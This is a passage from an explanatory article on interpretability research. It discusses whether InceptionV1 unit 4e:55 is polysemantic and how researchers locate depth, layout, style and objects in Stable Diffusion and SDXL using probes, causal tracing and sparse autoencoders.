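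These claims have different kinds of support. Cammarata identified the V shape and the pose units by judging what sets of images have in common. Anyone can check the claim that nothing uses the combination against the network's public weights.

### Changing the architecture

The essay's most important experiments involve newly trained networks. Cammarata argues that InceptionV1's late layers were hard to read because the design trained them badly and the tools of the time were weak. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with the kinds of architectural improvements that engineers have adopted since 2014 to help deep layers learn. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable units in the original network's last layer, but he estimates that 99–100% of the units in the new version's last layer are easily interpretable.

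A shortage of units can't easily explain this result, because the new network has no more units than the old one. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If the superposition hypothesis were right, the smaller networks should contain more unrelated mixtures. He reports that units in the smaller networks just cover broader concepts. For example, a small network may have one unit for all cars, while a large one has many units for different kinds.

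Although the networks were trained as an experiment, the percentage depends on how strictly one judges what is "easily interpretable". Superposition is also least necessary in the last layer, because the original design has 1,024 units there for ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The middle layers, where 4e:55 is, are a better test, as are smaller versions if they have far fewer units than labels. Cammarata describes the new network as broadly legible throughout and has published it for others to browse.

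If every unit in the new network is readable, this shows that a network of this size can learn the task without units that are hard to read, but it does not establish what the old network's units represent. Leavitt and Morcos's low-selectivity networks had a similar limitation.

The new network could also hold other concepts in its weaker activations. Cammarata acknowledges, in discussing language models, that the share of units with a single function depends on how far down the activation range one looks. La Rosa and colleagues had already found that lower activation ranges in image classifiers match different concepts.

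### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes what he calls recursive generalization to explain the mixtures that remain. During training, a unit first responds to one thing, then also to something related, and then to something related to that. In his example from a language model, a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might think the mixture was arbitrary.

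Training works by small corrections, so such growth is plausible. If the outline of a car front already slightly activates a cat-face unit, and this helps the network label cars, training will strengthen the response. Extending an existing unit in this way may be easier than building a new one. Cammarata also reports visual evidence of this. He retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, followed the least readable units he could find through training, and saw them extend into neighbouring concepts.

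Superposition and recursive generalization can both produce a unit that responds to two things with no obvious connection. Under superposition, the two share a unit because they rarely occur together, whereas under recursive generalization they share it because each was similar to something the unit already detected. To help distinguish these explanations, one could train the same design several times from different random weights. If the pairings are arbitrary, cats should share a unit with cars in one network and with something else, such as teapots, in another. If similarity explains the pairings, the same ones should recur. Recurrence would not be conclusive, because every network would learn from the same data, in which cats and cars rarely occur together, so superposition could also produce that pairing repeatedly.

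A weakness of this hypothesis is that a long enough chain of similarities can connect almost any two things, so an observer who sees only the end result can always propose such a chain. To test the hypothesis, researchers need to show that the unit passed through the intermediate steps, using copies of the network from different stages of training. The chain for "do it yourself" is short and specific. For 4e:55, the corresponding claim would be that the unit's response spread from one V-shaped object to the next during training.

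### Replies to the essay

The essay calls itself an informal research essay and a working hypothesis. Goodfire also benefits commercially from good news about the prospects of interpretability. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) describes how Goodfire develops an interpretability platform, Ember, with its customers, and IBTimes UK gives the company's valuation in February 2026 as $1.25 billion. However, Goodfire's staff include pioneers of sparse autoencoders, the method the essay describes as mostly unnecessary.

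Most of the public argument was about language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is the positive or negative end of a unit's range. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had found only 1.7% of units interpretable. According to the commentary in thezvi, the two figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison: Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model studied in the 2023 project, and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen units had one main meaning. Since the model is the same, the increase must come from better tools, a more generous standard, or both.

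Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This objection applies directly to 4e:55, because "V shape" is abstract enough to fit many photographs, which makes it easy to confirm by looking at examples.

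Nanda also doubts that a description of single units can be complete. In an example reported by Hindustan Times, a unit for pointed objects might have a harmless meaning by itself but be part of a dangerous plan when active together with a unit for socks. Even if every unit had one clear meaning, researchers would still have to find out what combinations of units do.

Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, according to a summary of his comments to MIT Technology Review in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). That is fair to the V-shape reading, which began with a few seconds of looking, but less fair to the retrained networks, which others can rate and try to reproduce. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, whose reply Newsroom America also summarises, estimates that people understand less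 than 0.01% of leading models' internal processes, and objects that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His point is about how much of a large language model remains unexplained, so it could be right even if Cammarata is right about every unit in InceptionV1.

According to Newsroom America, Cammarata accepts that some people have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of units matter.

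### Deciding between the readings

New images could separate the two readings of 4e:55, provided that the experimenters write down their predictions first. They could edit pictures so that the outline and the details vary independently:

| New image | Unit detects only a V shape | Unit combines unrelated cat and car patterns | V shape, plus cat or car details |
|---|---|---|---|
| a plain wedge with no object | strong | weak | moderate |
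| a cat's eyes and whiskers in a round outline | weak | strong | moderate |
| an unfamiliar pointed object, such as a paper aeroplane | strong | weak | moderate |
| an ordinary cat face | strong | strong | strong |

The last column corresponds to the revised essay. An ordinary cat face gives the same result in every case, so looking at more cats and cars cannot settle the dispute. The pool table is more informative, but a defender of superposition could treat it as one more unrelated item in the mixture. That reply becomes less convincing with every new V-shaped object that activates the unit as predicted.

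A comparison with random directions would address Nanda's complaint about loose definitions. Researchers could mix the units of block 4e at random, as Bau and colleagues did with AlexNet, and collect the images that most activate each real unit and each mixture. Raters would describe what the images in each set have in common, without knowing which sets came from real units. Other raters would then use the descriptions to pick out new images that activate the same unit or mixture. If people found "one main job" about as often for random mixtures as for real units, the standard would be too loose to distinguish them. Bau and colleagues found far fewer concepts after mixing, but their list covered concepts like airplanes and colours, not a pose shared by dogs and cars.

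Even if real units did better than random mixtures, that would not refute superposition, because random mixtures would almost always miss the combinations that store concepts. Sparse autoencoder directions are a harder comparison. If units are the natural parts of Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1, an autoencoder trained on it should mostly return single units. If it keeps finding combinations that predict new images better than single units do, the units leave something out. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper of 10 November, includes random-direction baselines, but it studies a language model, in which most units have one dominant role and some are polysemantic.

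The weights after 4e:55 are a further test, because both readings require other units to distinguish a cat from a car but predict different kinds of units. If 4e:55 detects a V shape, a later cat unit should combine it with units for fur, ears or whiskers, and a later car unit should combine it with units for wheels or metal. Each of these other units would have a clear meaning. If 4e:55 is in superposition, the other units should be mixtures too, perhaps one for cats and bridges and another for cats and bread, which have only cats in common. The same inspection for the dog units in block 4d would show whether any later unit has positive weights from all of them and becomes active on cars. If such a unit stopped responding to cars when an experimenter removed the car signal from the dog units, that would contradict Cammarata's statement that nothing reads the combination.

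## Where Stable Diffusion holds depth, layout and objects

Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model released in 2022, runs the same U-Net many times for each picture, so researchers look at both the U-Net block and the denoising step to find a concept. InceptionV1 processes a photograph in a single pass, so a layer and a unit number are enough to locate a response.

The U-Net works on a compressed picture of 64 by 64 positions, which it shrinks to 8 by 8 at the bottleneck between its two halves. Besides convolutional layers, most blocks contain self-attention layers, in which each position can take information from every other position, and cross-attention layers, in which it takes information from the prompt.

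### How words act on positions

A text encoder called CLIP turns each word of the prompt into a list of numbers. In a cross-attention layer, each position p computes a query q from its own activations, and each word w supplies a key k and a value v. The layer then computes

```
weight(p, w)  = softmax over all words of (q_p · k_w / √d)
update at p   = Σ weight(p, w) · v_w
```

where d is the length of a key. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If the prompt had only the words "monkey" and "hat", with scores of 2 and 0 at some position, the weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12, and the position would mostly receive the value for "monkey". Each layer does this several times in parallel, in what engineers call heads. The words' lists stay the same at every denoising step, but the queries change as the picture forms.

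For each word, the weights form a map over the picture. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) enlarged these maps to full size and added them up over all heads, layers and steps to get one heat map per word. They tested the heat maps on 100 pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.0 made from ordinary captions, with every object outlined by hand. At the best threshold, the heat maps for nouns reached a mean IoU of 60.7% with the outlines, compared with 21.1% for marking the whole picture. The figure was 58.3% for captions with randomly swapped nouns, which describe scenes that training probably never covered.

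High overlap alone is weak evidence, because a large weight has little effect if the word's value is small. The weights at each position add up to 1, so some words get weight even where no word is relevant. The text encoder also mixes information between words, so the list for "hat" may contain information about the monkey.

Interventions give better evidence that the maps matter. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that modifies the maps to preserve the layout when the words change. Tang and colleagues used it on the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed". When they replaced "rusty" with "wooden" and kept the maps fixed, the shovel and the shed both turned wooden. Keeping the maps fixed therefore preserves much of the layout, but an adjective can still affect the whole scene.

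Tang and colleagues also connected the maps to a common failure, where a prompt for a giraffe and a zebra produces only one of them. They generated 1,000 pictures from prompts that each named two things. Both things appeared in 52% of the pictures if they belonged to the same category, such as wild animals, and in 61% if they did not. The two words' maps overlapped by an average of 46.7% in the first group and 22.9% in the second. Both things also appeared much less often when the maps overlapped strongly. It is uncertain whether the overlap causes the failure or results from it, because if only one animal forms, both words' maps would tend to fall on that animal. Maps from the earliest steps, before any animal is visible, would be more informative than sums over all steps. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* presents a tool for comparing two words' maps step by step.

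Researchers still use word maps but have changed how they combine them. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) prioritizes the heads that respond most to the concept in question, whereas Tang and colleagues treated all heads alike. Newer generators pose a larger problem because the maps cannot account for all of the prompt's influence. According to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025), the diffusion transformer FLUX.1 converts each word and image patch into a list of 3,072 numbers and passes these lists through shared attention layers. It also feeds in a summary of the whole prompt together with the step number. One can still extract a map for each word from the attention layers, but the summary affects the picture without any word-by-word weights.

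### Reading depth from a noisy picture

The prompt "car in the street" contains nothing about how far away each part of the street is. Stable Diffusion nevertheless draws streets that recede, although its first version trained only on flat pictures with captions. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, examined whether the U-Net represents depth and the division between the main object and its background. They proceeded as follows:

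1. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each and recorded the activations. After discarding offensive pictures, distorted ones and those without depth, such as black-and-white comics, they had 617, of which 246 were for training probes and 371 for testing them.
2. They labelled the finished pictures with two existing networks. MiDaS estimates relative depth at every pixel, and TRACER outlines the most conspicuous object.
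3. They trained a separate linear probe for each of the 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps, which makes 240 probes for each property. At every position, the probe multiplies each unit's activation by a learned weight and adds up the results.
4. They enlarged the probe's predictions and compared them with the labels of the test pictures.

The probes are linear because a more powerful probe could compute depth from any sufficiently detailed description of the picture. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the network's activations, so it can do little more than read off depth that is already represented in them.

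For the object, Chen and colleagues measured the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the predicted and labelled areas. Dice is higher than IoU for the same partial overlap, and a Dice of 0.85 equals an IoU of 0.74. For depth, they measured the root mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Source of the activations | Object (Dice), step 5 | Object (Dice), step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
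|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained U-Net | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| the network that compresses and decodes pictures | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| U-Net with random weights, best result | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The probes' accuracy rose steeply over the first five steps and then hardly changed. At the last step, the depth error was 0.52 to 0.56 in the layers just before the bottleneck, 0.59 at the bottleneck, and 0.47 to 0.52 just after it. Probes on convolutional layers generally did worse, perhaps because estimating depth requires information from the whole picture, and a small filter covers only part of it.

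A probe could outline the main object at step 2, when TRACER detected nothing in the decoded picture. A probe could also recover the layout of a hotel room at step 5, whereas MiDaS could not do so until step 11. The result is less surprising than this comparison suggests, because MiDaS and TRACER are designed for clean photographs, while the U-Net was trained on noisy pictures. The sampler also adds no new noise during sampling, so the prompt and the starting noise determine the finished picture. The probes show that within a few steps the U-Net converts this information into a form that a weighted sum can extract.

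The randomly weighted U-Net tests whether a probe with many weights, 1,280 for some layers, could find a pattern that predicts depth in any large collection of numbers. The probes' poor scores on it make this unlikely. A second control, the decoding network, shows that little of the depth information can be read linearly from the compressed picture itself.

Neither control rules out indirect cues to depth. Sky is far away, the ground at the bottom of a picture is usually near, and backgrounds are often blurred. If a layer had units for sky, ground and faces but none for distance, a weighted sum of these units could still predict depth fairly well. One could test this with pictures where the cues conflict, such as a painted sky on a wall close to the viewer.

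### Why a probe needs an intervention

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Suppose two units, h₁ and h₂, both equal the nearness of an object, and the next layer computes

1 · h₁ + 0 · h₂

A probe that reads only h₁ and one that reads only h₂ are both perfectly accurate, so you can't tell from their accuracy that the network ignores h₂. You can tell by changing each value, because raising h₁ by 1 raises the next layer's result by 1, while raising h₂ by 1 doesn't change it.

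Chen and colleagues therefore used their probes to change the activations. For each 512-pixel-wide test picture, they shifted the main object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. They did this in five different ways per picture, for 1,855 trials in total. They then generated the picture again from the same prompt and starting noise. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations at each self-attention layer in the U-Net's second half until the probe predicted the shifted outline.

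The median Dice overlap with the shifted outline was 0.69 for objects in the new pictures, up from 0.46 for those in the original pictures (an IoU of about 0.53, up from 0.30). The object usually moved towards the intended place but did not fill it exactly. Changes at later steps did not move the object effectively, which fits the finding that its position emerges early.

To test depth, researchers shifted the whole depth map and intervened at all self-attention layers during the first three denoising steps to make the picture match it. The median error between the intended map and the new picture's depth was 0.63, compared with 1.02 without the intervention. In a few further examples, they inserted a second object into the depth map and moved it further back. A second object appeared in the picture, and it became blurred or, in one case, smaller as they moved it back.

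These results meet the second grade of evidence, since changing the activations that the probes read changes the layout. A stricter baseline would change the activations by the same amount in random directions, though random changes are unlikely to put an object in a chosen place. A more serious problem is that the interventions may have changed several features at once. A direction that predicts "main object" may also carry "face" or "sharp texture", and the two experiments overlap because the main object is usually also the nearest. The interventions therefore show that these directions have a causal role, but not that depth is separate from the features that correlate with it.

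Other work on Stable Diffusion supports the claim that it represents some geometry. *Viewpoint Textual Inversion* (2023) reports an artificial word that controls the viewpoint of a scene through cross-attention. To produce new views from a single image, the method needed training on fewer than 100 three-dimensional scenes, whereas competing methods used more than 100,000, so much of the geometry was probably already in the model. *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (2023) finds that Stable Diffusion represents depth, shadows and which objects support which, but is less reliable on materials and on occlusion, where one thing hides part of another. The weakness on occlusion fits what Chen and colleagues measured. A depth map has one number for each visible point and contains nothing about what lies behind it. (Geometric errors in finished pictures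 are a separate test.)

All these results concern early versions of Stable Diffusion. Probing needs only activations and labels, so researchers can apply the same method to a diffusion transformer. They would have to test whether depth becomes readable as early there, since such a model has no grid that shrinks and grows.

### Editing through the bottleneck

Depth was harder to read at the bottleneck than in the layers around it, partly because an 8-by-8 grid is coarse. But the bottleneck might be a good place to find properties of the whole picture. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) tested whether adding a pattern Δh to the bottleneck's activations changes a picture in a predictable way. They used diffusion models without text input, trained on faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms or paintings. To find a Δh for smiling, they kept the model's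 weights fixed and adjusted Δh until the change in the picture, as measured by CLIP, matched the difference between the phrases "face" and "smiling face". They also penalized other changes to the picture.

They also altered the denoising process. Each step combines a predicted clean picture P with a term D that points back towards the current noisy one:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P + D

Both terms depend on the network's noise estimate, and a change Δε to that estimate affects them in opposite directions. What remains is

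Δε · (√(1 − α_t − β_t) − √(1 − α_t)) / √(1 − β_t)

where α_t is the picture's share of the mixture and β_t is the small amount of noise that belongs to this step. With α_t = 0.5 and β_t = 0.001, only about 0.07% of the change survives. Kwon and colleagues therefore applied Δh when computing P and left D alone. This may be less necessary than it seems, because small remainders add up over hundreds of steps, and *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) obtained similar edits without it.

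A single Δh made different faces smile. Doubling it strengthened the smile, reversing it weakened the smile, and adding a second pattern for "young" changed both smile and age. A Δh averaged over pictures and steps had almost the same effect on faces. The evidence comes mainly from example pictures, but it suggests that one Δh can be reused across images and denoising steps. The pictures stayed realistic when Kwon and colleagues added random patterns of the same size to the bottleneck, whereas random changes to the noise estimate badly distorted them.

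The method could also turn churches into factories and make poodles smile, although the training pictures contained few or no factories or smiling poodles. As with the hats on horses in StyleGAN, this does not show that the model had stored "factory" at the bottleneck. The edits rarely changed the overall style or anything apart from the main object.

Kwon and colleagues left Stable Diffusion to future research, and later papers have been more cautious about the bottleneck. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) points out that not all information in a diffusion model passes through it. The U-Net's shortcuts carry detail around the bottleneck, so a concept could affect the picture without being represented there. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) objects that "semantic" is ill-defined, and cites a finding that distances between colours resemble those in human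 perception in StyleGAN's latent space but not in diffusion models. *FluxSpace* (2025) argues that bottleneck activations can still mix several attributes, and works with newer transformer-based models instead. *RemEdit* (2026) still edits at the bottleneck but disputes that the bottleneck's stability comes from linearity. Editing at the bottleneck still works, but the claim that meaning is located specifically in this layer has not held up, and diffusion transformers have no such layer.

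### Causal tracing

Kwon and colleagues chose their layer in advance. Causal tracing tests all layers in turn. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it from language models to Stable Diffusion. For a prompt such as "a dog in the style of Van Gogh", it works like this:

1. **Clean run.** Generate a picture normally and save the activations of every layer at every denoising step.
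2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the numbers that represent "Van Gogh" before they enter the text encoder or the U-Net. The picture no longer has the style.
3. **Restored run.** Repeat the corrupted run, but at one chosen layer replace the activations with those from the clean run, at every step. Let all other layers compute as usual.
4. **Score.** Measure with CLIP how well the restored picture fits the prompt, and compare this with the corrupted picture. A large improvement marks the layer as causal.

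The researchers repeated the third and fourth steps for each of the U-Net's 70 layers and, word by word, for the text encoder's layers. They used hundreds of prompts about objects, styles, colours and actions, and set the threshold for "causal" using human ratings.

Causal layers were spread widely across the U-Net, with more in the second half, and they differed by attribute. Restoring the first self-attention layer recovered style but not objects, colours or actions, and a cross-attention layer at the bottleneck mattered only for actions. The text encoder had only one causal location, the first self-attention layer at the last word of the subject ("Gogh" in this example).

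Basu and colleagues then edited that layer with a formula much like the one for StyleGAN, so that "Van Gogh" gave the same output as "painting". The edit took less than a second and removed the style from the pictures, while the same edit to any of the 11 later layers did not. They also updated who the model drew as "the President of the US". After that edit, the pictures matched Joe Biden better than Donald Trump, and the CLIP score for Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Here, unlike in several language models, tracing predicted where editing would work.

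The corruption enters just before the text encoder's first layer, so restoring that layer's output at the last subject word repairs the damage almost at its source. In later layers, the corrupted information has already spread to other words, so repairing one word is no longer enough. This result would be expected even if the first layer only passed on *which* artist the prompt names and the U-Net contained everything about brushstrokes, so it doesn't show that the first layer stores what a Van Gogh looks like.

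The finding that knowledge is spread over the U-Net can also be interpreted another way. The clean activations that the experimenters copy come from a run that is already drawing the correct picture, so copying them at every step may restore much of that picture along with the style. Basu and colleagues found that even when they corrupted the entire prompt, restoring certain layers brought back something close to the original image. A layer can therefore look causal because it carries the half-finished picture, regardless of what it stores about Van Gogh.

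### Removing the prompt from a few layers

The contrast between the text encoder and the U-Net did not hold for all later models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on several of them in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Stable Diffusion 2.1 again had a single causal place in its text encoder. They found none in the text encoders of SDXL, a larger successor that combines two of them, or DeepFloyd, which uses a different kind. Only about 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net were causal, and no layer in DeepFloyd's U-Net was strongly causal.

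They therefore tried another intervention, giving a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a changed prompt, "in the style of painting", while all other layers received the original with the artist's name. If the style vanished, those layers controlled it. They tested every group of neighbouring layers of a given size and looked for the smallest size that removed the style.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers starting at the eighth controlled style, and two starting at the sixth controlled objects and facts. In SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, three starting at the 45th controlled style, and five starting at the 15th controlled objects. This looks like a contradiction, since the 2023 study had found that cross-attention layers were mostly not causal. But the two tests ask different things. Suppose a style appears only if layers 8 and 9 *both* receive the artist's name:

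| Intervention | Layer 8 receives the name | Layer 9 receives the name | Style appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| tracing: restore layer 8 only | yes | no | no |
| tracing: restore layer 9 only | no | yes | no |
| changed prompt for both layers | no | no | no |
| original prompt for both layers | yes | yes | yes |

If a style needs two layers together, tracing would find no causal layer, because neither is sufficient alone, but changing the prompt would correctly show that the style depends on the pair. If either layer were sufficient alone, tracing would mark both as causal, while changing the prompt for just one of them would have no effect. A statement that knowledge is "localised" or "distributed" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test it is based on.

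The layers that Basu and colleagues found in 2024 also control style because they have to receive its name, but other layers may still produce the style's appearance. In DeepFloyd, the controlling layers varied with the prompt, with three layers starting at the sixth for "the British Monarch" and a group starting at the 12th for "the President of the United States". Researchers also cannot apply the test unchanged to FLUX.1, where words and image patches share attention layers and the lists of numbers representing the words change from one layer to the next. A substitute prompt in three layers would have to replace lists that already contain information from the picture.

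## Following sparse features through SDXL and diffusion transformers

Causal tracing shows which layers of Stable Diffusion affect a style or an object, but it copies the activations of a whole layer, so it doesn't show whether two layers represent a horse in the same way, or whether the network still uses its first representation of the horse thirty denoising steps later. To follow a concept through the network, researchers need smaller parts of the activations that they can recognise in other layers and at other steps. Several groups have looked for these parts with sparse autoencoders, the method that Gorton applied to InceptionV1.

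### What each block's features do

SDXL Turbo is a version of SDXL trained to produce a picture in one to four denoising steps instead of dozens. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied it with one step, so concepts could differ between blocks but not between steps. The model's U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that receive the prompt. The researchers switched off each block in turn and kept the four whose absence changed the pictures most: down.2.1 in the first half of the U-Net, mid.0 at the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the second half.

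Each block adds an update to the activations passing through it. At each position, this update is the block's output minus its input, a list of 1,280 numbers. Surkov and colleagues collected updates for 1.5 million prompts and trained a separate dictionary for each block, usually with 5,120 sparse features. Their autoencoders keep only the k largest feature strengths at each position, with k between 10 and 160, and set the rest to zero. They have no penalty on feature strengths.

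The researchers switch a feature on in part of a picture by adding a multiple of its direction to the block's update there, and weaken it by subtracting the direction. In a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, weakening one feature of down.2.1 removed the strings of lights in the background, and weakening another changed the type of suit. Features of up.0.0 affected details such as buttons and collars, while features of up.0.1 changed the shadows or hair colour.

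The table gives the average change in colour, out of a maximum of 765, after the researchers subtracted ten times a feature's usual contribution. (The original heading lists the two regions in the opposite order, but the accompanying text supports the order here.)

| Block | What its features mainly affect | Change where the feature is active | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | composition, whole objects | 148.2 | 116.0 |
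| mid.0 | subtle changes, hard to describe | 69.2 | 32.2 |
| up.0.0 | local details | 105.3 | 38.4 |
| up.0.1 | colour, texture, lighting | 125.0 | 26.8 |

A further test used an empty prompt and switched off every feature in the block except one. In down.2.1, the remaining feature often produced a related object, while in up.0.1 it produced something like a sheet of texture. The language model GPT-4o had written a caption for each down.2.1 feature, based on pictures that activate it. The new pictures matched these captions with an average CLIP similarity of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the pictures that activate the feature most and 0.12 for random ones. GPT-4o never received the new pictures, so the match is good evidence that the features can cause what their captions describe.

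The features are less reliable as detectors. For each feature of down.2.1, Surkov and colleagues generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest to its caption. The feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% for the random baseline. Either many features miss examples of their own concept or many captions are inaccurate.

To compare features with single units, the researchers generated pairs of pictures from the same noise and from prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They found the features that differed most between the two pictures and transferred them from one to the other. In eight of nine categories of edit, transferring features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than transferring single units did, for the same amount of overall change. Transferring features also worked better than transferring the whole difference in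 activations, though that simpler method was highly effective too. The exception was deleting an object, where the edit often moved the object instead of removing it.

Most of the selected features came from up.0.1 for edits to colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 for other edits. Few came from down.2.1, despite its strong effects. This may be because the two pictures in a pair share their starting noise and most of their prompt, so they already have similar compositions. How important a block seems therefore depends on which pictures an experimenter compares.

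### From one step to many

Surkov and colleagues then applied the same dictionaries, without further training, to SDXL Turbo with four steps and to the original SDXL with 20. The dictionaries still reconstructed the activations well, and the features active at one step largely remained active at the next. This is evidence that the models reuse features across steps. It is weaker evidence that separate networks develop the same features, because SDXL Turbo is a further-trained version of SDXL and may have kept its features.

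Switching on features in SDXL needs some care, because SDXL uses classifier-free guidance. At each step the network runs once with the prompt and once without it, which gives two noise estimates, ε_c and ε_u. The sampler combines them as

ε = ε_u + w · (ε_c − ε_u)

where w is often about 7.5. Suppose a feature changes the estimate by δ. If an experimenter adds the feature in both runs, the difference in brackets stays the same and ε changes only by δ. Adding it only in the run with the prompt changes ε by 7.5δ. Adding it there and subtracting it in the other run changes ε by (2w − 1)δ, or 14δ. This explains why a "tiger texture" feature had no visible effect when Surkov and colleagues added it in both runs but worked when they added it in one. A failed intervention may thus be due to the sampling procedure, even if the feature does have a causal role.

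In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) examined how features change over 50 denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained separate dictionaries for three blocks and for the first, middle and last steps. To label the features, they generated 40,000 pictures and had other networks outline the objects. They gave a feature an object's name if the area where the feature was active overlapped the object's outlined area with an IoU above 0.5. They could then use the features active at each position to predict where each object named in the prompt would appear in the finished picture.

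At the first step, when the network's estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognisable, predictions from the bottleneck already had a mean IoU of about 0.26. They improved until the middle of the process and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues had used probes to find the main object at the second step, and this result extends the evidence for early layout to many kinds of object. But an IoU of 0.26 is hard to judge without a baseline. In Tang and colleagues' test on different pictures, marking the whole picture as the object gave 0.21.

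Interventions provide stronger evidence. Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine each of ten objects to a chosen quarter of the picture by adding the object's features there and subtracting them elsewhere. They also added features at every position for a cartoon look, a beach scene or a painting. Each intervention was at the bottleneck, during a single stage of denoising.

| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edits that raised the CLIP score | Average rise in score | Change to the picture (LPIPS) |
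|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

An object would be in the right quarter of the image 25% of the time by chance, so only the early-stage layout edits clearly worked. In one example from the middle stage, the features for "book" turned a teacup into a book but left the large book where it was. Style edits worked best in the middle stage. Early edits rearranged the picture without giving it the style, and late edits changed only fine texture. The success rates for style are inflated because any rise in the CLIP score counted as a success, and even random changes would sometimes raise it.

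The layout edits also differed in strength between stages, at 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. The weaker edits could therefore explain some of the fall from 80% to 35%. They are unlikely to explain all of it, since the middle-stage edits already distorted the pictures without moving the objects. Tinaz and colleagues suggest that the early edits had to be so strong because the U-Net's shortcuts carry unedited information around the bottleneck.

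Some features were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that these are artefacts, which arise because the autoencoder must activate k features even when fewer are meaningful. Some may instead reflect the network's representation of position. Surkov and colleagues could read the row and column of a position from SDXL Turbo's activations with over 95% accuracy.

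### Why separate dictionaries can't identify a feature across blocks

Two features can share a label without being the same feature. Suppose the dictionaries for down.2.1 and up.0.1 each have a feature labelled "horse". The first might determine where the horse stands and the second the texture of its coat, but both would get that label because both are active on horses.

Different features in two dictionaries don't show that two blocks represent horses differently. One autoencoder might learn features for "horse" and "dog", while another learns "four-legged body" and "brown fur", and both could reconstruct the same activations well. Which features an autoencoder learns can depend on the dictionary's size and its random starting values. Comparing the features' directions doesn't solve the problem, because the layers between two blocks transform the activations, and the same direction may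 have a different effect after each block.

Dictionaries for different steps of one block have the same problem. Tinaz and colleagues state that features are not directly comparable across steps, so they matched style features by how similar their labels were. The cartoon style matched feature 1722 at all three steps, which is unlikely to be a coincidence when each dictionary has 5,120 features. The dictionaries may have started training from the same random values, which could let a feature keep its number if the activations changed little. But the features for beaches and paintings had different numbers at each step, so feature numbers are not a reliable way to match features across steps.

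### One dictionary for four blocks and fifty steps

Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, tried to avoid this problem by training a single dictionary of 10,240 features on all 50 steps and on the same four blocks of SDXL that Surkov and colleagues had chosen in SDXL Turbo. For one position, it works as follows:

1. Take the block's update x and divide it by the typical size of that block's updates.
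2. Pass it through a block adapter, x + U_b V_b x. The matrices U_b and V_b are specific to the block, but this correction can depend on only 16 directions in the 1,280-dimensional space.
3. Use a shared encoder to compute a strength for every feature. Add a learned correction for the denoising step and a small one for the combination of block and step.
4. Keep the 20 largest positive strengths and set the rest to zero.
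5. Multiply each strength by the feature's direction and add up the results.

The last step uses the same directions for every block and denoising step. Feature 6223, for example, always adds the same pattern to the reconstruction, so it can be called the same feature across blocks and steps.

The shared dictionary left an average of 0.400 of the variance in the activations unexplained, compared with 0.492 for the separate dictionaries of the same width that Surkov's group had trained for the four blocks. SharedSAE also has only 28.1 million parameters, while the four separate dictionaries have 104.9 million in total. If each block represented concepts in an unrelated way, a shared dictionary would probably do worse.

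However, the two figures come from different tasks. Lei and Yao ran the separate dictionaries on SDXL Turbo with one step and no guidance, and SharedSAE on the full 50-step process of SDXL. Activations that change predictably over 50 steps may be easier to reconstruct, especially for an autoencoder that receives the step number. The number of active features, k, may also differ. Surkov and colleagues kept k at 10 when they varied the width of their dictionaries, so a published dictionary with 10,240 features probably used 10 at a time, half as many as SharedSAE. In Tinaz and colleagues' dictionaries for text-conditioned activations, doubling k from 10 to 20 lowered the scaled error by 0.06 to 0.09, nearly as much as the 0.092 gap between the two figures. A fair comparison would require training separate dictionaries on the same 50-step activations, with the same k.

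The training objective also favours sharing. One of its terms is

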